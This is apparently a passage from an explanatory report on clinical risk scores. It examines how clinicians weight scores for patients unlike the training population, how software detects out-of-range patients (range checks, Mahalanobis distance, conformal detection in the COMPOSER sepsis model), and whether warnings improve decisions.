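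False alarms tend to make clinicians rely too little on a score, and a population shift can produce them. In the earlier example, a score moved from a hospital where 10% of patients had the outcome to one where 3% did. Among patients with a score of 30%, the share who were false alarms rose from 70% to 89%. If nine alerts in ten are false, a clinician who dismisses every alert unread is right nine times in ten but misses every real case. The habit may well continue after the hospital recalibrates the score, because a clinician who no longer reads the alerts has no way to notice the change.

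Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithm aversion*, found that people who had watched a forecasting formula make errors became less willing to use it, even when it beat human forecasters. Their participants were not clinicians making clinical decisions, but Nicolson and colleagues saw something similar among clinicians, whose agreement that they would be comfortable using such a model in practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5 over the study, although the model had made their estimates more accurate. Several had found its explanations confusing, and one lost interest in its estimates and did worse as a result.

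This seems to conflict with the findings of Vinas and colleagues, whose physicians kept following a worthless label through 60 patients. The difference is probably how visible the error was. An explanation that highlights the wrong part of an image looks wrong immediately. In the drug experiments, no single recovery contradicted the label, so physicians had to compare recovery rates to notice the error. If so, clinicians will tend to abandon a good score after one obvious mistake and keep using a miscalibrated one whose errors show only across many patients.

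Legal risk mostly pushes clinicians towards following the advice. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (November 2026) reported on simulated malpractice cases in which a radiologist missed an abnormality and the patient was seriously harmed. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues ran the experiment with more than 1,300 participants and published it in *NEJM AI* in June 2025 (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

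When the AI had flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient in a case about a brain bleed, and 78.7% did in a case about lung cancer. Both shares were lower when the AI had also missed the abnormality. Fewer jurors sided with the patient when they learned the AI's error rate.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* gave 282 participants a hypothetical case and varied how the radiologist worked with the AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment as a follow-up to the work on error rates. Bettelheim reports that double-checking the AI's results could lower perceived liability, but the check takes time that clinicians may not have.

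The mock trials measured jurors' opinions rather than doctors' behavior, and they involved scans, which experts can re-examine later. A doctor who overrides a high sepsis score might face a similar accusation, since the chart would show the warning. Doctors also have more legal reason to act on a warning than to dismiss it, because a family may have grounds to sue if a patient dies after a dismissed warning, while a patient who has an unnecessary scan after a false alarm seldom has much of a case. Bernstein therefore worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra tests because an AI system has flagged something they do not believe is there.

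## Do people adjust on their own when a patient is unlike the training population?

Although fear of a lawsuit gives doctors a reason to act on every warning in the same way, they should give a risk score less weight when a patient is unlike the training population. If clinicians made this adjustment on their own, hospitals would have much less need for flags, clinician training or new models. The right size of the adjustment depends partly on how well the clinician can judge the patient without the score.

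### How much weight the score deserves

Suppose that a clinician and a score each estimate the same patient's risk. It is easiest to combine the two on the log-odds scale, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 50% is 0 on this scale, and a risk of 20% is about −1.39. Suppose also that both estimates are right on average (unbiased) and that their errors are unrelated (independent). If the score gets weight w, the combined estimate is

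w × score + (1 − w) × clinician's estimate

and its expected squared error is

w² × score's variance + (1 − w)² × clinician's variance

where the variance is the average squared error of each estimate taken alone. Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

w = clinician's variance / (clinician's variance + score's variance)

This amounts to weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance.

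Suppose a clinician's log-odds estimates have an error variance of 1, so the odds are typically off by a factor of about 2.7. The score's error variance is 0.25 for familiar patients (a factor of about 1.6) and 4 for out-of-range patients (a factor of about 7.4).

| Patient | Score's variance | Clinician's variance | Best weight for the score | Error at best weight | Error at a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
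| In range | 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Out of range for the score only | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Out of range for both | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A clinician who always gives the score a weight of 0.5 relies on it too little for familiar patients. When a patient is out of range for the score but not for the clinician, the same weight is too high, and the clinician's error is 1.25, compared with 1.00 if they ignored the score.

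In percentages, suppose the clinician estimates 20% and the score gives 50%. The best combined estimate is 43% if the patient resembles the training population, and 25% if the patient doesn't and only the score is less reliable as a result. A clinician who habitually weights the two equally gets 33% in both cases. If the rule is to treat above 30%, that clinician treats both patients, which is right for the typical patient and wrong for the unusual one.

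As the last row of the table shows, a type of patient that is rare in the training records may be just as rare in the clinician's own experience, and then it is correct to give the score and the clinician's judgment equal weight. Until someone has measured how well clinicians judge unusual patients without the score, we can learn little from whether they rely on it less for those patients.

The score from the earlier example, which moved from a hospital where 10% of patients had the outcome to one where 3% did, is biased upward by about 1.28 on the log-odds scale for every patient. A clinician who knows this should subtract 1.28 and then use a weight of 0.8 as before, because the bias has not made the score any noisier. If the clinician suspects a bias of that size but doesn't know its direction, they can't subtract it. Its square (1.64) then counts as extra variance, and the score's best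 weight falls to about 0.35.

Shared information matters even more. If a misleading blood result leads both the clinician and the score astray, their errors are correlated, and the best weight becomes

w = (clinician's variance − c) / (clinician's variance + score's variance − 2c)

where c is the covariance of the two errors. With a correlation of 0.5, c is 0.25 for the familiar patient and 1 for the patient who is out of range for the score only. The best weights come out at exactly 1 and 0. The clinician should copy the score in one case and ignore it in the other, and a fixed weight of 0.5 does badly in both (errors of 0.44 and 1.75, against 0.25 and 1.00).

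Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion from a more general model. They define the value of advice as how much it would reduce the loss of someone who already has other information and combines the two perfectly. They then subtract a penalty for combining them badly, so advice does harm when the penalty exceeds its value. In their model, people who treat shared evidence as independent always gain from advice when the overlap is small. When the overlap is moderate, they lose from weak advice and gain from strong advice. When it is large, it is better for either the person or the machine to decide alone. The paper is purely theoretical, but it suggests why out-of-range patients are a hard case. The score adds less information for them, while the clinician's habits, and therefore the penalty, may stay the same.

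### Young defendants and short biographies

None of the studies below observed clinicians using a risk score. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) comes closest to the case of an out-of-range patient, because it deliberately left some kinds of cases out of its models' training data. One model, trained only on defendants aged 25 or older, predicted whether an American defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. Another, trained only on defendants aged 26 or older, predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A third, trained only on online biographies of at least 281 characters, guessed which of five professions a person had.

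For each task they recruited 1,296 crowdworkers, who each judged 10 cases from inside the training range and 10 from outside it. The participants were in six groups of 216. Three groups saw the model's prediction with every case and three did not, although two of those three had practised with its predictions beforehand. The accuracy of the group with no help at all gives a baseline:

| Task | Cases | People alone | Model alone |
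|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | In range | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| Pretrial release | Out of range | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | In range | 60.0% | 65.5% |
| Reoffending | Out of range | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | In range | 63.5% | 84.1% |
| Profession | Out of range | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Random guessing would score 50% on the two defendant tasks, so neither people nor the model judged the younger defendants well. Both were less accurate for younger defendants than for older ones, so these tasks resemble the last row of the earlier table. The model's predictions deserved more weight than people's judgments for older defendants and roughly equal weight for younger ones. In the profession task, the model was more accurate than people throughout.

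Participants seemed to adjust sensibly to the younger defendants. Their answers matched the model's less often, by roughly 10 percentage points in both tasks involving defendants. In the pretrial task, all six groups were also less likely to share its wrong answers. In the profession task, agreement was if anything slightly higher for cases unlike the training data, and participants who saw the predictions were no better at rejecting wrong ones.

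But "all six groups" includes the three that saw no predictions while deciding, so those three could not have been adjusting how far they followed the model's advice. People's judgments apparently differed more from the model's when defendants were younger. In the reoffending task, agreement with wrong predictions fell detectably in only three groups, and two of those saw no predictions either.

To show that people adjust, a study would have to find that seeing the prediction sways them less out of range than in range. Liu and colleagues found that displaying predictions generally made people more likely to agree with wrong ones, for both younger and older defendants, but made no detectable difference to accuracy in either defendant task. The pretrial result is therefore weak evidence that people trust a model less out of range, even though it looks like the best evidence that they catch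 its errors there.

Comments from 15 students in a pilot study suggest that people tend to disagree with a model when its explanation clashes with their intuition. One student wondered why the pretrial model treated a violent offence as a sign that the defendant would keep to the terms of release, when the opposite seemed more likely. A person could raise that objection about a defendant of any age. In the main experiment, some participants could change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed. They found this more useful than a fixed explanation, but it did not make them better at rejecting wrong predictions.

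In the profession task, people working alone were more accurate with short biographies (68.4%) than with long ones (63.5%). People may still have felt that a short biography gave them too little information, which Liu and colleagues suggest is why they turned to the model.

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, ran a randomised experiment on covariate shift, a change in the mix of cases. They found that people relied on the model more for cases unlike its training data than for familiar ones. By the weighting formula, relying on it more is right only if people's own judgment worsens more than the model's does on the unfamiliar cases.

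### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Crowdworkers judging strangers for a small fee may not behave like professionals. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used a software fault to study trained staff making real decisions. Call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, most reports came with a score from 1 to 20 reflecting the risk that authorities would later remove a child from the home or that someone would report the family again. When the score for removal was 18 or more, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

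Because of the fault, some database queries returned zeros in place of the family's real data. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with what the workers did, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

- Workers investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that carried the label by mistake.
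- Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest.
- When a case should have carried the mandatory label, they investigated it at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if the removal score on screen was more than 12 points too low.
- They were less successful with scores that were too high, which made a clear difference to their decisions only at the top of the scale.

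The workers paid some attention to the tool. They investigated 58% of high-risk cases (those with a recalculated removal score of 18 or more) before its introduction and 71% afterwards, while the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%. They also seem to have chosen well which cases to investigate. Among the investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for the family more than half the time if the displayed score had been too low, and 15% of the time otherwise.

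This is the most encouraging field evidence of the group, but it does not show that workers noticed the errors. A worker who gave every score the same moderate weight and otherwise relied on the phone call and the county's records would also investigate more of the underscored cases, because the records look worse. The flat rate among high-risk cases is harder to explain this way, since a fixed weight should have lowered the rate where the displayed score was lowest. However, a fault that turns real values into zeros may distort scores most for families with long histories, and those may have been the cases in which any experienced worker would see the danger.

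A software fault is also easier for users to correct for than a population shift. The hotline workers could look up the correct information in the county's data system. When a patient is unlike the training population, every input may be correct, and reading the chart more carefully will not show the doctor that the model's training data lacked similar patients. The hotline case is closer to a sepsis score that treats a missing blood result as normal. It gives some reason to think that clinicians who read the chart will often reach the right decision despite that kind of error.

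De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that learning the job before the score existed helped the workers, and they ask whether newer staff would do as well. The tool also gave a score without an explanation. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers they didn't need to open the records.

People do not always correct underestimates more readily than overestimates. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

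### Knowing something the score does not

Clinicians often have information that a model lacks. A doctor can see that a patient looks exhausted, or hear from his daughter that he stopped taking his tablets last week. The nurses in Michigan knew in 2020 that the ward was full of patients with a new disease.

When a clinician knows a fact that the score leaves out, it is better to start from the score and adjust for that fact's effect than to use the averaging formula. Averaging suits two noisy readings of the same quantity, such as two thermometers in one room. Suppose a score puts the risk at 10%, but the doctor knows that the patient has stopped a drug that the model does not record, and that stopping it triples the odds of the outcome. The risk is then 25%. If the doctor also estimates 25%, averaging that estimate with the score on the log-odds scale gives 16%, which is too low.

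For the next patient, the doctor again estimates 25% and the score is again 10%, but this time the model already accounts for everything the doctor has seen. Splitting the difference still gives 16%, which is probably too high if the score is reliable for such patients.

People tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's and keep the same weight from case to case, whether or not they know something useful that the algorithm does not. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this habit naive advice weighting. It leads people to follow the algorithm too closely when their own knowledge is valuable and not closely enough when it isn't. In an online experiment where participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions, the habit raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

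In two further experiments, showing participants which features the algorithm used cut their error by 25%, even though they could not see how it worked. A method that discouraged averaging and had people use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm cut error by 34%. People seem to average partly because they do not know what the algorithm has already taken into account, and so cannot tell which of their own facts are new.

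Forecasting sales is very different from treating patients, and clinicians know far more about their field than these participants did about the products. But many clinicians would struggle to list the inputs of the score on their screen, and not knowing them could easily lead to the same habit. A list of inputs would solve only part of the problem. A doctor could see from it that the model has not counted the missed tablets, but not that the training population included hardly anyone over 90. For that, the doctor needs a description of the training population or a warning about the individual patient, like the warnings DiSorbo and colleagues tested in *Warnings and Endorsements*.

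Slow or missing feedback makes it even harder to learn where a score fails. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, ran three experiments on how people decide how much to trust a model when they seldom learn whether it was right. They found that people judge the model by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. This works fairly well if their confidence is justified. But a clinician and a model that both learned from ordinary patients may make the same mistake about an unusual one, and the clinician would then trust the score more because it matched their own judgment.

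Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found in their fact-checking experiment that people were overconfident in their own information. This overconfidence can look like good adjustment. Suppose the clinician whose variance is 1 believes it is 0.25 but knows exactly how accurate the score is for each group of patients. The formula then gives the score a weight of 0.5 for familiar patients and 0.06 for those who are out of range for the score only. An observer would see the clinician rely on the score much less for the right patients, but both weights are too low (the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2). The mistake raises the expected error more for familiar patients, from 0.20 to 0.31, than for the unusual ones, from 0.80 to 0.90.

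## How can software tell that a patient is out of range?

Few clinicians can tell at the bedside whether a patient resembles those the model was trained on, but software can check this before it shows the score. The simplest methods check one input at a time. Others measure how unusual the patient's inputs are in combination, or how much several models disagree about the same patient. Researchers have tested nearly all of these methods on stored records, without clinicians, so the results mostly show which patients the methods flag.

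### Limits on single inputs

A range check sets a lower and an upper limit for each input. For example, a heart-risk calculator built on people aged 40 to 79 can withhold a result for a 35-year-old. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues built the sepsis model COMPOSER on adults in emergency departments and intensive care (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, 2021). They left out anyone without a recorded heart rate or blood pressure, and anyone who had stayed in the unit for more than 21 days. A hospital can easily program these limits into its software, which would then withhold the score for a child or a patient on an ordinary ward.

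Range checks are simple and catch typing errors such as a weight of 700 kg. Setting the limits is harder. COMPOSER, for example, uses 40 clinical variables. If a check flagged the most extreme 1% of values for each one, and the variables were independent, 33% of ordinary patients would have at least one flagged value (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.33). Real measurements tend to rise and fall together, which lowers that figure, but it would probably still be too high for a busy ward. Wider limits reduce the false flags but catch little except gross errors.

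Range checks also miss unusual combinations of values. The patient in the earlier example, who had both a very slow pulse and high lactate, would pass both range checks.

### Unusual combinations

Systolic and diastolic blood pressure usually rise together. Suppose their correlation in the training population is 0.8, and both are measured in standard deviations from the average. One patient has high systolic and high diastolic pressure, at (1.5, 1.5). Another has high systolic but low diastolic pressure, at (1.5, −1.5). About 13% of people are at least 1.5 standard deviations from the average on any one measurement, so a sensible range check would accept both patients.

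The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For two standardised measurements a and b with correlation r, its square is

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

- For the patient at (1.5, 1.5), D² = (2.25 − 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 2.5.
- For the patient at (1.5, −1.5), D² = (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 22.5.

If the measurements follow a bell curve, 95% of the training population has a D² below about 6. The patient with two high pressures is well inside that cut-off, but only about one person in 77,000 would be as far out as the second patient. The gap between two closely correlated measurements is normally small, and the second patient's gap of 3 is almost five times the usual spread.

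With more inputs, the formula is D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where x is the patient's list of measurements, μ is the list of averages, and Σ is the table of variances and covariances. A hospital needs only μ and Σ from the developers, so they don't have to share patient records.

Extra inputs can hide an odd pair of values, though. Suppose the patient at (1.5, −1.5) has 38 other measurements, all unremarkable and unrelated to blood pressure. These add about 38 to D² on average, which brings the total to about 60.5, just above the 95% cut-off of 56 for 40 inputs. With 98 other measurements, the total is about 120.5 and the cut-off for 100 inputs is 124, so the software would usually miss the same odd pair.

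Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured a similar problem in image models. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful features improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the useful features differed for each kind of unfamiliar image, so developers could not have chosen them in advance.

An autoencoder can handle data that do not follow a bell-shaped distribution. It is a neural network that compresses each patient's data into a few numbers and then reconstructs the original data from them. After training on one group of patients, it usually reconstructs patients unlike them badly, so the size of the error serves as a measure of how far a patient is from that group.

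### Counting stranger patients

The cut-off of 6 is only right if the measurements follow a bell curve, and many clinical measurements do not. Conformal detection avoids that assumption by counting. The developers choose any measure of strangeness, such as the Mahalanobis distance, and calculate it for a reference set of M familiar patients and for the new one. The new patient's conformal p-value is

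p = (number of reference patients at least as strange as the new patient) / M

If 30 of 1,000 reference patients are at least as strange as the new patient, the p-value is 0.03. Software that flags everyone with a p-value of 0.05 or less will flag about 5% of new patients from the same population as the reference set, however the data are distributed. This limits false flags, but the share of out-of-range patients the software catches depends on how well the developers chose the measure of strangeness.

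### A sepsis model that can answer "indeterminate"

COMPOSER uses conformal detection to decide whether to calculate a sepsis score. Shashikumar and colleagues developed it at UC San Diego and tested it there and at Emory University Hospital, on 515,720 patients in all. Every hour the software condenses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and recent trends into a shorter list of numbers, giving less weight to old measurements. It compares this list with two reference sets, one from septic patients and one from non-septic patients, and measures strangeness by how little the list resembles those in each set. If the p-value is above 0.05 for either set, the software calculates a sepsis score. Otherwise it labels that hour "indeterminate" and gives no score.

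Using two reference sets let the developers control separately how often the software rejected septic and non-septic cases. They chose the sets by trying various limits on missing data and prediction error and keeping the combination that worked best, with extra weight on not missing sepsis. "Indeterminate" is therefore closer to meaning "unlike the cases this model handles well" than "unlike the training population".

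That choice probably explains why the software rejected more than 5% of cases, even at the hospital that supplied the training records. In intensive care, it rejected 24.6% to 27.8% of non-septic hours and 12.4% to 13.9% of septic hours. In emergency departments, it rejected 13.6% to 16.1% of non-septic hours and 6.5% to 9.9% of septic hours. Most septic patients still got a score at some point because the software tried again every hour. In the typical cohort, only 1.1% of septic patients had all their septic hours rejected.

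In Emory's intensive care units, there were 85% fewer false alarms than with an ordinary neural network using the same inputs: 0.043 per patient-hour instead of 0.296. For a 20-bed unit, that means fewer than one false alarm an hour instead of about six. In Emory's emergency department, there were 78% fewer.

It is unclear how much of this came from the label, because COMPOSER also differed from the ordinary network in how it treated old and missing measurements. In Emory's intensive care units, the share of non-septic hours that set off an alarm was about 24 percentage points lower with COMPOSER than with the ordinary network. COMPOSER rejected roughly a quarter of non-septic hours, so the label could explain the whole difference only if nearly all of them would otherwise have set off false alarms.

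The share of alarms that were correct rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. If false alarms fell by 85%, that share should have risen steeply, unless correct alarms fell almost as much or the two figures count alarms differently.

Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is not obvious how clinicians should treat an indeterminate case differently from one with a low score. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by the underlying risk score and by how much data is missing, so that the message could include advice such as ordering more blood tests. An unscored patient with few results on file may only need those tests, while one with a full set of unusual results needs a doctor's own assessment.

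### Fewer deaths in two emergency departments

UC San Diego later put COMPOSER into routine use in two emergency departments, starting in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared outcomes before and after the introduction in 6,217 patients with sepsis, 1,152 of them from the five months after it. In those five months, 9.5% of the patients died in hospital, compared with 11.4% in a statistical forecast based on earlier months. The difference of 1.9 percentage points amounts to about 22 fewer deaths than expected.

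Mortality had averaged 10.3% before the introduction, so it fell by only 0.8 percentage points. More than half of the estimated benefit depends on the forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. The forecast accounted for season, Covid infections, patients' other illnesses and how busy the departments were, and it may well be right, but the study had no comparison group from the same months. Mortality fell clearly at only one of the two hospitals, and the nurses had also received training and regular feedback on sepsis.

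Even if COMPOSER did save lives, the study can't show whether the "indeterminate" label helped, because it compared having the whole alert system with not having it and didn't test a version without the label. Nurses got an alert only when a score passed the threshold, so the study also didn't test how they would respond to a message that a patient was unfamiliar. In over half of the alerts the nurse chose "Will Notify MD Immediately", and those patients got antibiotics sooner. An accurate alert without any out-of-range check could have had the same effect.

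The team's next version addressed borderline scores, which mean the model is unsure about the outcome and often occur with familiar patients. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, had a language model read the clinical notes whenever COMPOSER's score was between 0.5 and 0.75, close to the alarm threshold. The share of alarms that were correct rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, and the system caught almost as many sepsis cases as before. COMPOSER had already accepted the patients with borderline scores as suitable for scoring, so many of its false alarms evidently came from patients who did not look unusual.

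### When models disagree

Another approach is to build several models from the same records and compare their predictions for the patient. The predictions should be similar if the records include many patients like this one. If there are few, each model has to extrapolate, and the predictions may diverge.

Models may also agree closely about a patient who is out of range. Suppose three models multiply a standardised blood result by 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 to get the log-odds of death. For a patient with a result of 2, the models predict 83%, 88% and 92%. For a patient with a result of 10, far beyond anything in the records, all three predict more than 99.9%. If disagreement were used to measure uncertainty, the prediction for the second patient would wrongly appear more certain.

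In *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020) compared the established GRACE score with a second, much cruder estimate. GRACE estimates the risk of death within six months of a heart attack or an episode of unstable angina.

1. They took the averages, variances and covariances of the inputs from the training records, separately for patients who had died and patients who had survived.
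2. They used these to simulate more than a million patients of each kind, and calculated a GRACE score for each.
3. They counted how much more often each score occurred among the simulated deaths than among the simulated survivors, and combined this ratio with the overall death rate to get a second estimate of risk.
4. The difference between the two estimates, ignoring its sign, is the unreliability score.

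Suppose a patient's GRACE score corresponds to a 60% risk of death, and that this score is ten times as common among simulated deaths as among simulated survivors. If 7% of patients die overall, the odds of death are (0.07 / 0.93) × 10 = 0.753, which is a risk of 43%. The unreliability score is the difference between the two risks, 0.60 − 0.43 = 0.17. Myers and colleagues advise caution with the GRACE score when its unreliability score is above 0.11.

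They tested the method on about 29,000 patients whose data had not been used to develop the GRACE score. In the 1% with the highest unreliability scores, the GRACE score was worse calibrated, less accurate and worse at ranking patients by risk than in the other 99%. They also tested the method on a model that predicts stroke in hospital. That model also ranked patients worse in the 1% with the highest unreliability scores, but the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. A rival measure, which compares a patient's distance from past patients who had the outcome with the distance from those who did not, did not identify a group in which either model ranked patients worse.

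A clinician cannot tell from a high unreliability score whether the predicted risk is too high or too low. The GRACE score overestimated risk in the half of patients with higher unreliability scores, but underestimated it in the top 1%. A prediction with a low unreliability score can also be wrong, because both estimates may leave out the same important fact.

The formula is also limited because the only patient information it uses is the GRACE score. Two patients with the same GRACE score therefore always get the same unreliability score, however different they are. The method can find ranges of GRACE scores where predictions may be unreliable, but it cannot identify a patient with an unusual combination of measurements.

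### How well detectors do on hospital records

*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) describes an early test on hospital records from two American intensive care databases. The researchers trained models to predict death in hospital, left certain patient groups out of training, and checked whether the models' uncertainty was higher for those groups. They tried single neural networks, sets of networks and several other designs. The methods could pick out newborns, but for nearly every other group they did little better than guessing.

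Emergency admissions were the most worrying. The models were clearly worse at ranking these patients by risk (an AUC of 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for patients in general), but the models' uncertainty estimates barely separated them from other patients. When Ulmer and colleagues multiplied a random input by 10 or more, as a data error might, most models became more confident, much as the three models above do with an extreme blood result.

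Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, repeated the exercise with newer versions of the databases and 24 detection methods. The table gives results for an autoencoder, the Mahalanobis distance and the model's own confidence. The last two were applied to the same type of neural network. Each figure is the probability that the detector rates a random out-of-range patient as more unusual than a random in-range one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

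| Familiar patients | Out-of-range patients | Autoencoder | Mahalanobis distance | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU database | MIMIC-IV database | 0.965 | 0.969 | 0.636 |
| MIMIC-IV database | eICU database | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.195 |
| One type of intensive care unit | Other units | 0.794 | 0.740 | 0.650 |
| White patients | Other ethnic groups | 0.551 | 0.584 | 0.513 |
| Over 70 | 70 and under | 0.500 | 0.516 | 0.471 |
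| Unaltered records | One input multiplied by 10 | 0.805 | 0.744 | 0.494 |
| Unaltered records | One input multiplied by 1,000 | 0.900 | 0.913 | 0.168 |

(The ethnicity, age and multiplication results are from the eICU database.)

Distance-based methods were excellent at recognising records from another database but almost useless at recognising patients from a different age or ethnic group. An age limit would have caught every patient in the age test. The poor results may partly reflect real similarity between groups, since many 65-year-olds in intensive care have much the same measurements as 75-year-olds. Similarity does not explain the results for the multiplied inputs, where the altered value was certainly wrong and the better detectors still missed many cases.

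The model's own confidence was the weakest indicator that a patient was out of range. Li and colleagues explain why using the example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs. It may label an aeroplane "cat" with high confidence if the picture shares some feature that separates cats from dogs, because its training didn't require it to learn what an aeroplane looks like. Their evidence comes from images, but it fits the intensive care results well.

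Detectors can look much better when the input is obviously unlike the training data. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) found in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* that a skin-cancer model classified every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion. Methods including the Mahalanobis distance caught most such inputs, with over 95% accuracy in most of their tests on skin images, lung sounds and movement data. Hospital risk scores seldom receive inputs that are so clearly wrong. *CURE-OOD* (2026), a study of cancer survival, found that standard detectors can fail when CT scans come from scanners with different settings.

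Even a good detector produces mostly false flags if out-of-range patients are rare. Suppose one patient in 500 is out of range, and a detector flags 90% of such patients and 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 patients, it correctly flags 18 and wrongly flags 499, so about 3.5% of its flags are right. A stricter cut-off would reduce the false flags but miss more out-of-range patients.

### Unusual patients with good scores, ordinary patients with bad ones

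All of these tests measured whether a detector could recognise unfamiliar patients, but a clinician cares more about whether the score is wrong, and a model can score unfamiliar patients accurately. Ulmer and colleagues found that the patients in their two databases hardly overlapped when plotted together, yet models trained on one database predicted deaths in the other well. A detector that flagged every patient from the second hospital system would have correctly identified them as unfamiliar, but it would also have cast doubt on thousands of good predictions.

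The best evidence that predictions are worse for unfamiliar patients comes from a study of heart-valve patients. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) used records of 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had a new aortic valve inserted through a blood vessel. They trained a model to predict 30-day mortality on data from four hospitals and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each hospital in turn. An autoencoder ranked the patients at the fifth hospital by how little they resembled those at the other four. At every hospital, the prediction error was markedly higher for the patients the autoencoder classed as dissimilar. At one hospital, the error rose gradually with dissimilarity and then jumped in the most dissimilar tenth of patients.

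Some of that rise may be an artefact of how the study measured error. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted risks. This score rises when deaths are more common, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. If the model correctly predicts a 3% risk for everyone, the score is 0.029, and if it correctly predicts 10%, the score is 0.090. Unusual patients are often sicker, so this alone can make their predictions look worse. Myers and colleagues corrected for the death rate in each group before comparing errors, which makes their comparison easier to interpret.

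The Dutch study also found the opposite problem at one hospital, where the model did worse than expected even after the researchers weighted the patients to match those it was trained on. A clinician could not have predicted this from the patients' inputs. Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge that no clear boundary separates similar from different patients, so any cut-off for flagging a patient is partly a choice.

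A change in how patient data relate to the outcome is even harder to detect. If the same temperature, pulse and blood results now indicate a different risk, a detector that uses only those inputs will give the same answer as before. Even a perfect detector would raise no alert in the earlier example of the hospital where 3% of patients had the outcome instead of 10%.

Disagreement between models can help find some harmful shifts before outcomes are known. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, generate many plausible variants of a model and record the largest disagreement between any variant and the main model on batches of familiar patients. The software raises an alarm if the largest disagreement on a new batch exceeds nearly all of those earlier values. In tests on data that included hospital records, with a model predicting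 death within 14 days, the method rarely raised an alarm over harmless shifts. But it checks whole batches and cannot identify which patient has a bad score. Its guarantees also depend on assumptions about how the population has changed.

UC San Diego monitors both inputs and outcomes for COMPOSER, its sepsis model, because only outcomes reliably show when the link between the two has changed. Boussina and colleagues describe a dashboard that tracks whether the median of each input stays within limits set from the training population. Every two weeks the team also checks how many sepsis cases the model caught and how many of its alarms were correct.

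## Does flagging a patient or withholding the score improve decisions?

Software that recognises an out-of-range patient helps only if it leads the clinician to a better decision. A hospital can set it to show the score with a warning, show how often the model was right about similar past patients, or hide the score and leave the decision to the clinician. COMPOSER hides the score when it labels an hour "indeterminate". A sizeable experiment on hiding predictions involved clinicians, but the evidence on warnings and past records comes mostly from online participants doing other tasks.

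### A warning beside the score

A clinician who knows that a score is usually somewhat wrong can correct for it, but the right correction differs between patients. Suppose a score underestimates risk by 2 percentage points for patients like those the model was trained on and by 10 for patients unlike them. A clinician who can't tell the two groups apart might add 5 points to every score, making the estimate 3 points too high for the first group and 5 points too low for the second.

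Matthew DosSantos DiSorbo of Harvard Business School and colleagues call this habit naive adjusting. *Warnings and Endorsements* reports three online experiments in which people made predictions with an AI system's help. In the first, some participants saw only typical cases, some saw only outliers and some saw both. Those who saw both were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction. People who saw only outliers evidently adjusted fairly well, so the difficulty was changing the adjustment from case to case.

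In the second experiment, a warning shown when a case's inputs were outliers cut the distance from the best prediction by 35% on average. A message confirming that a case was typical (an "endorsement") cut it by 28%, and the two messages together cut it by 49%. In the third experiment, the messages were also effective for cases only just outside the range of the training data.

A 49% reduction is large, but it would not eliminate the problem. If the first experiment's penalty also applied in the second, people who got both messages would still have been 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who faced only one type of case.

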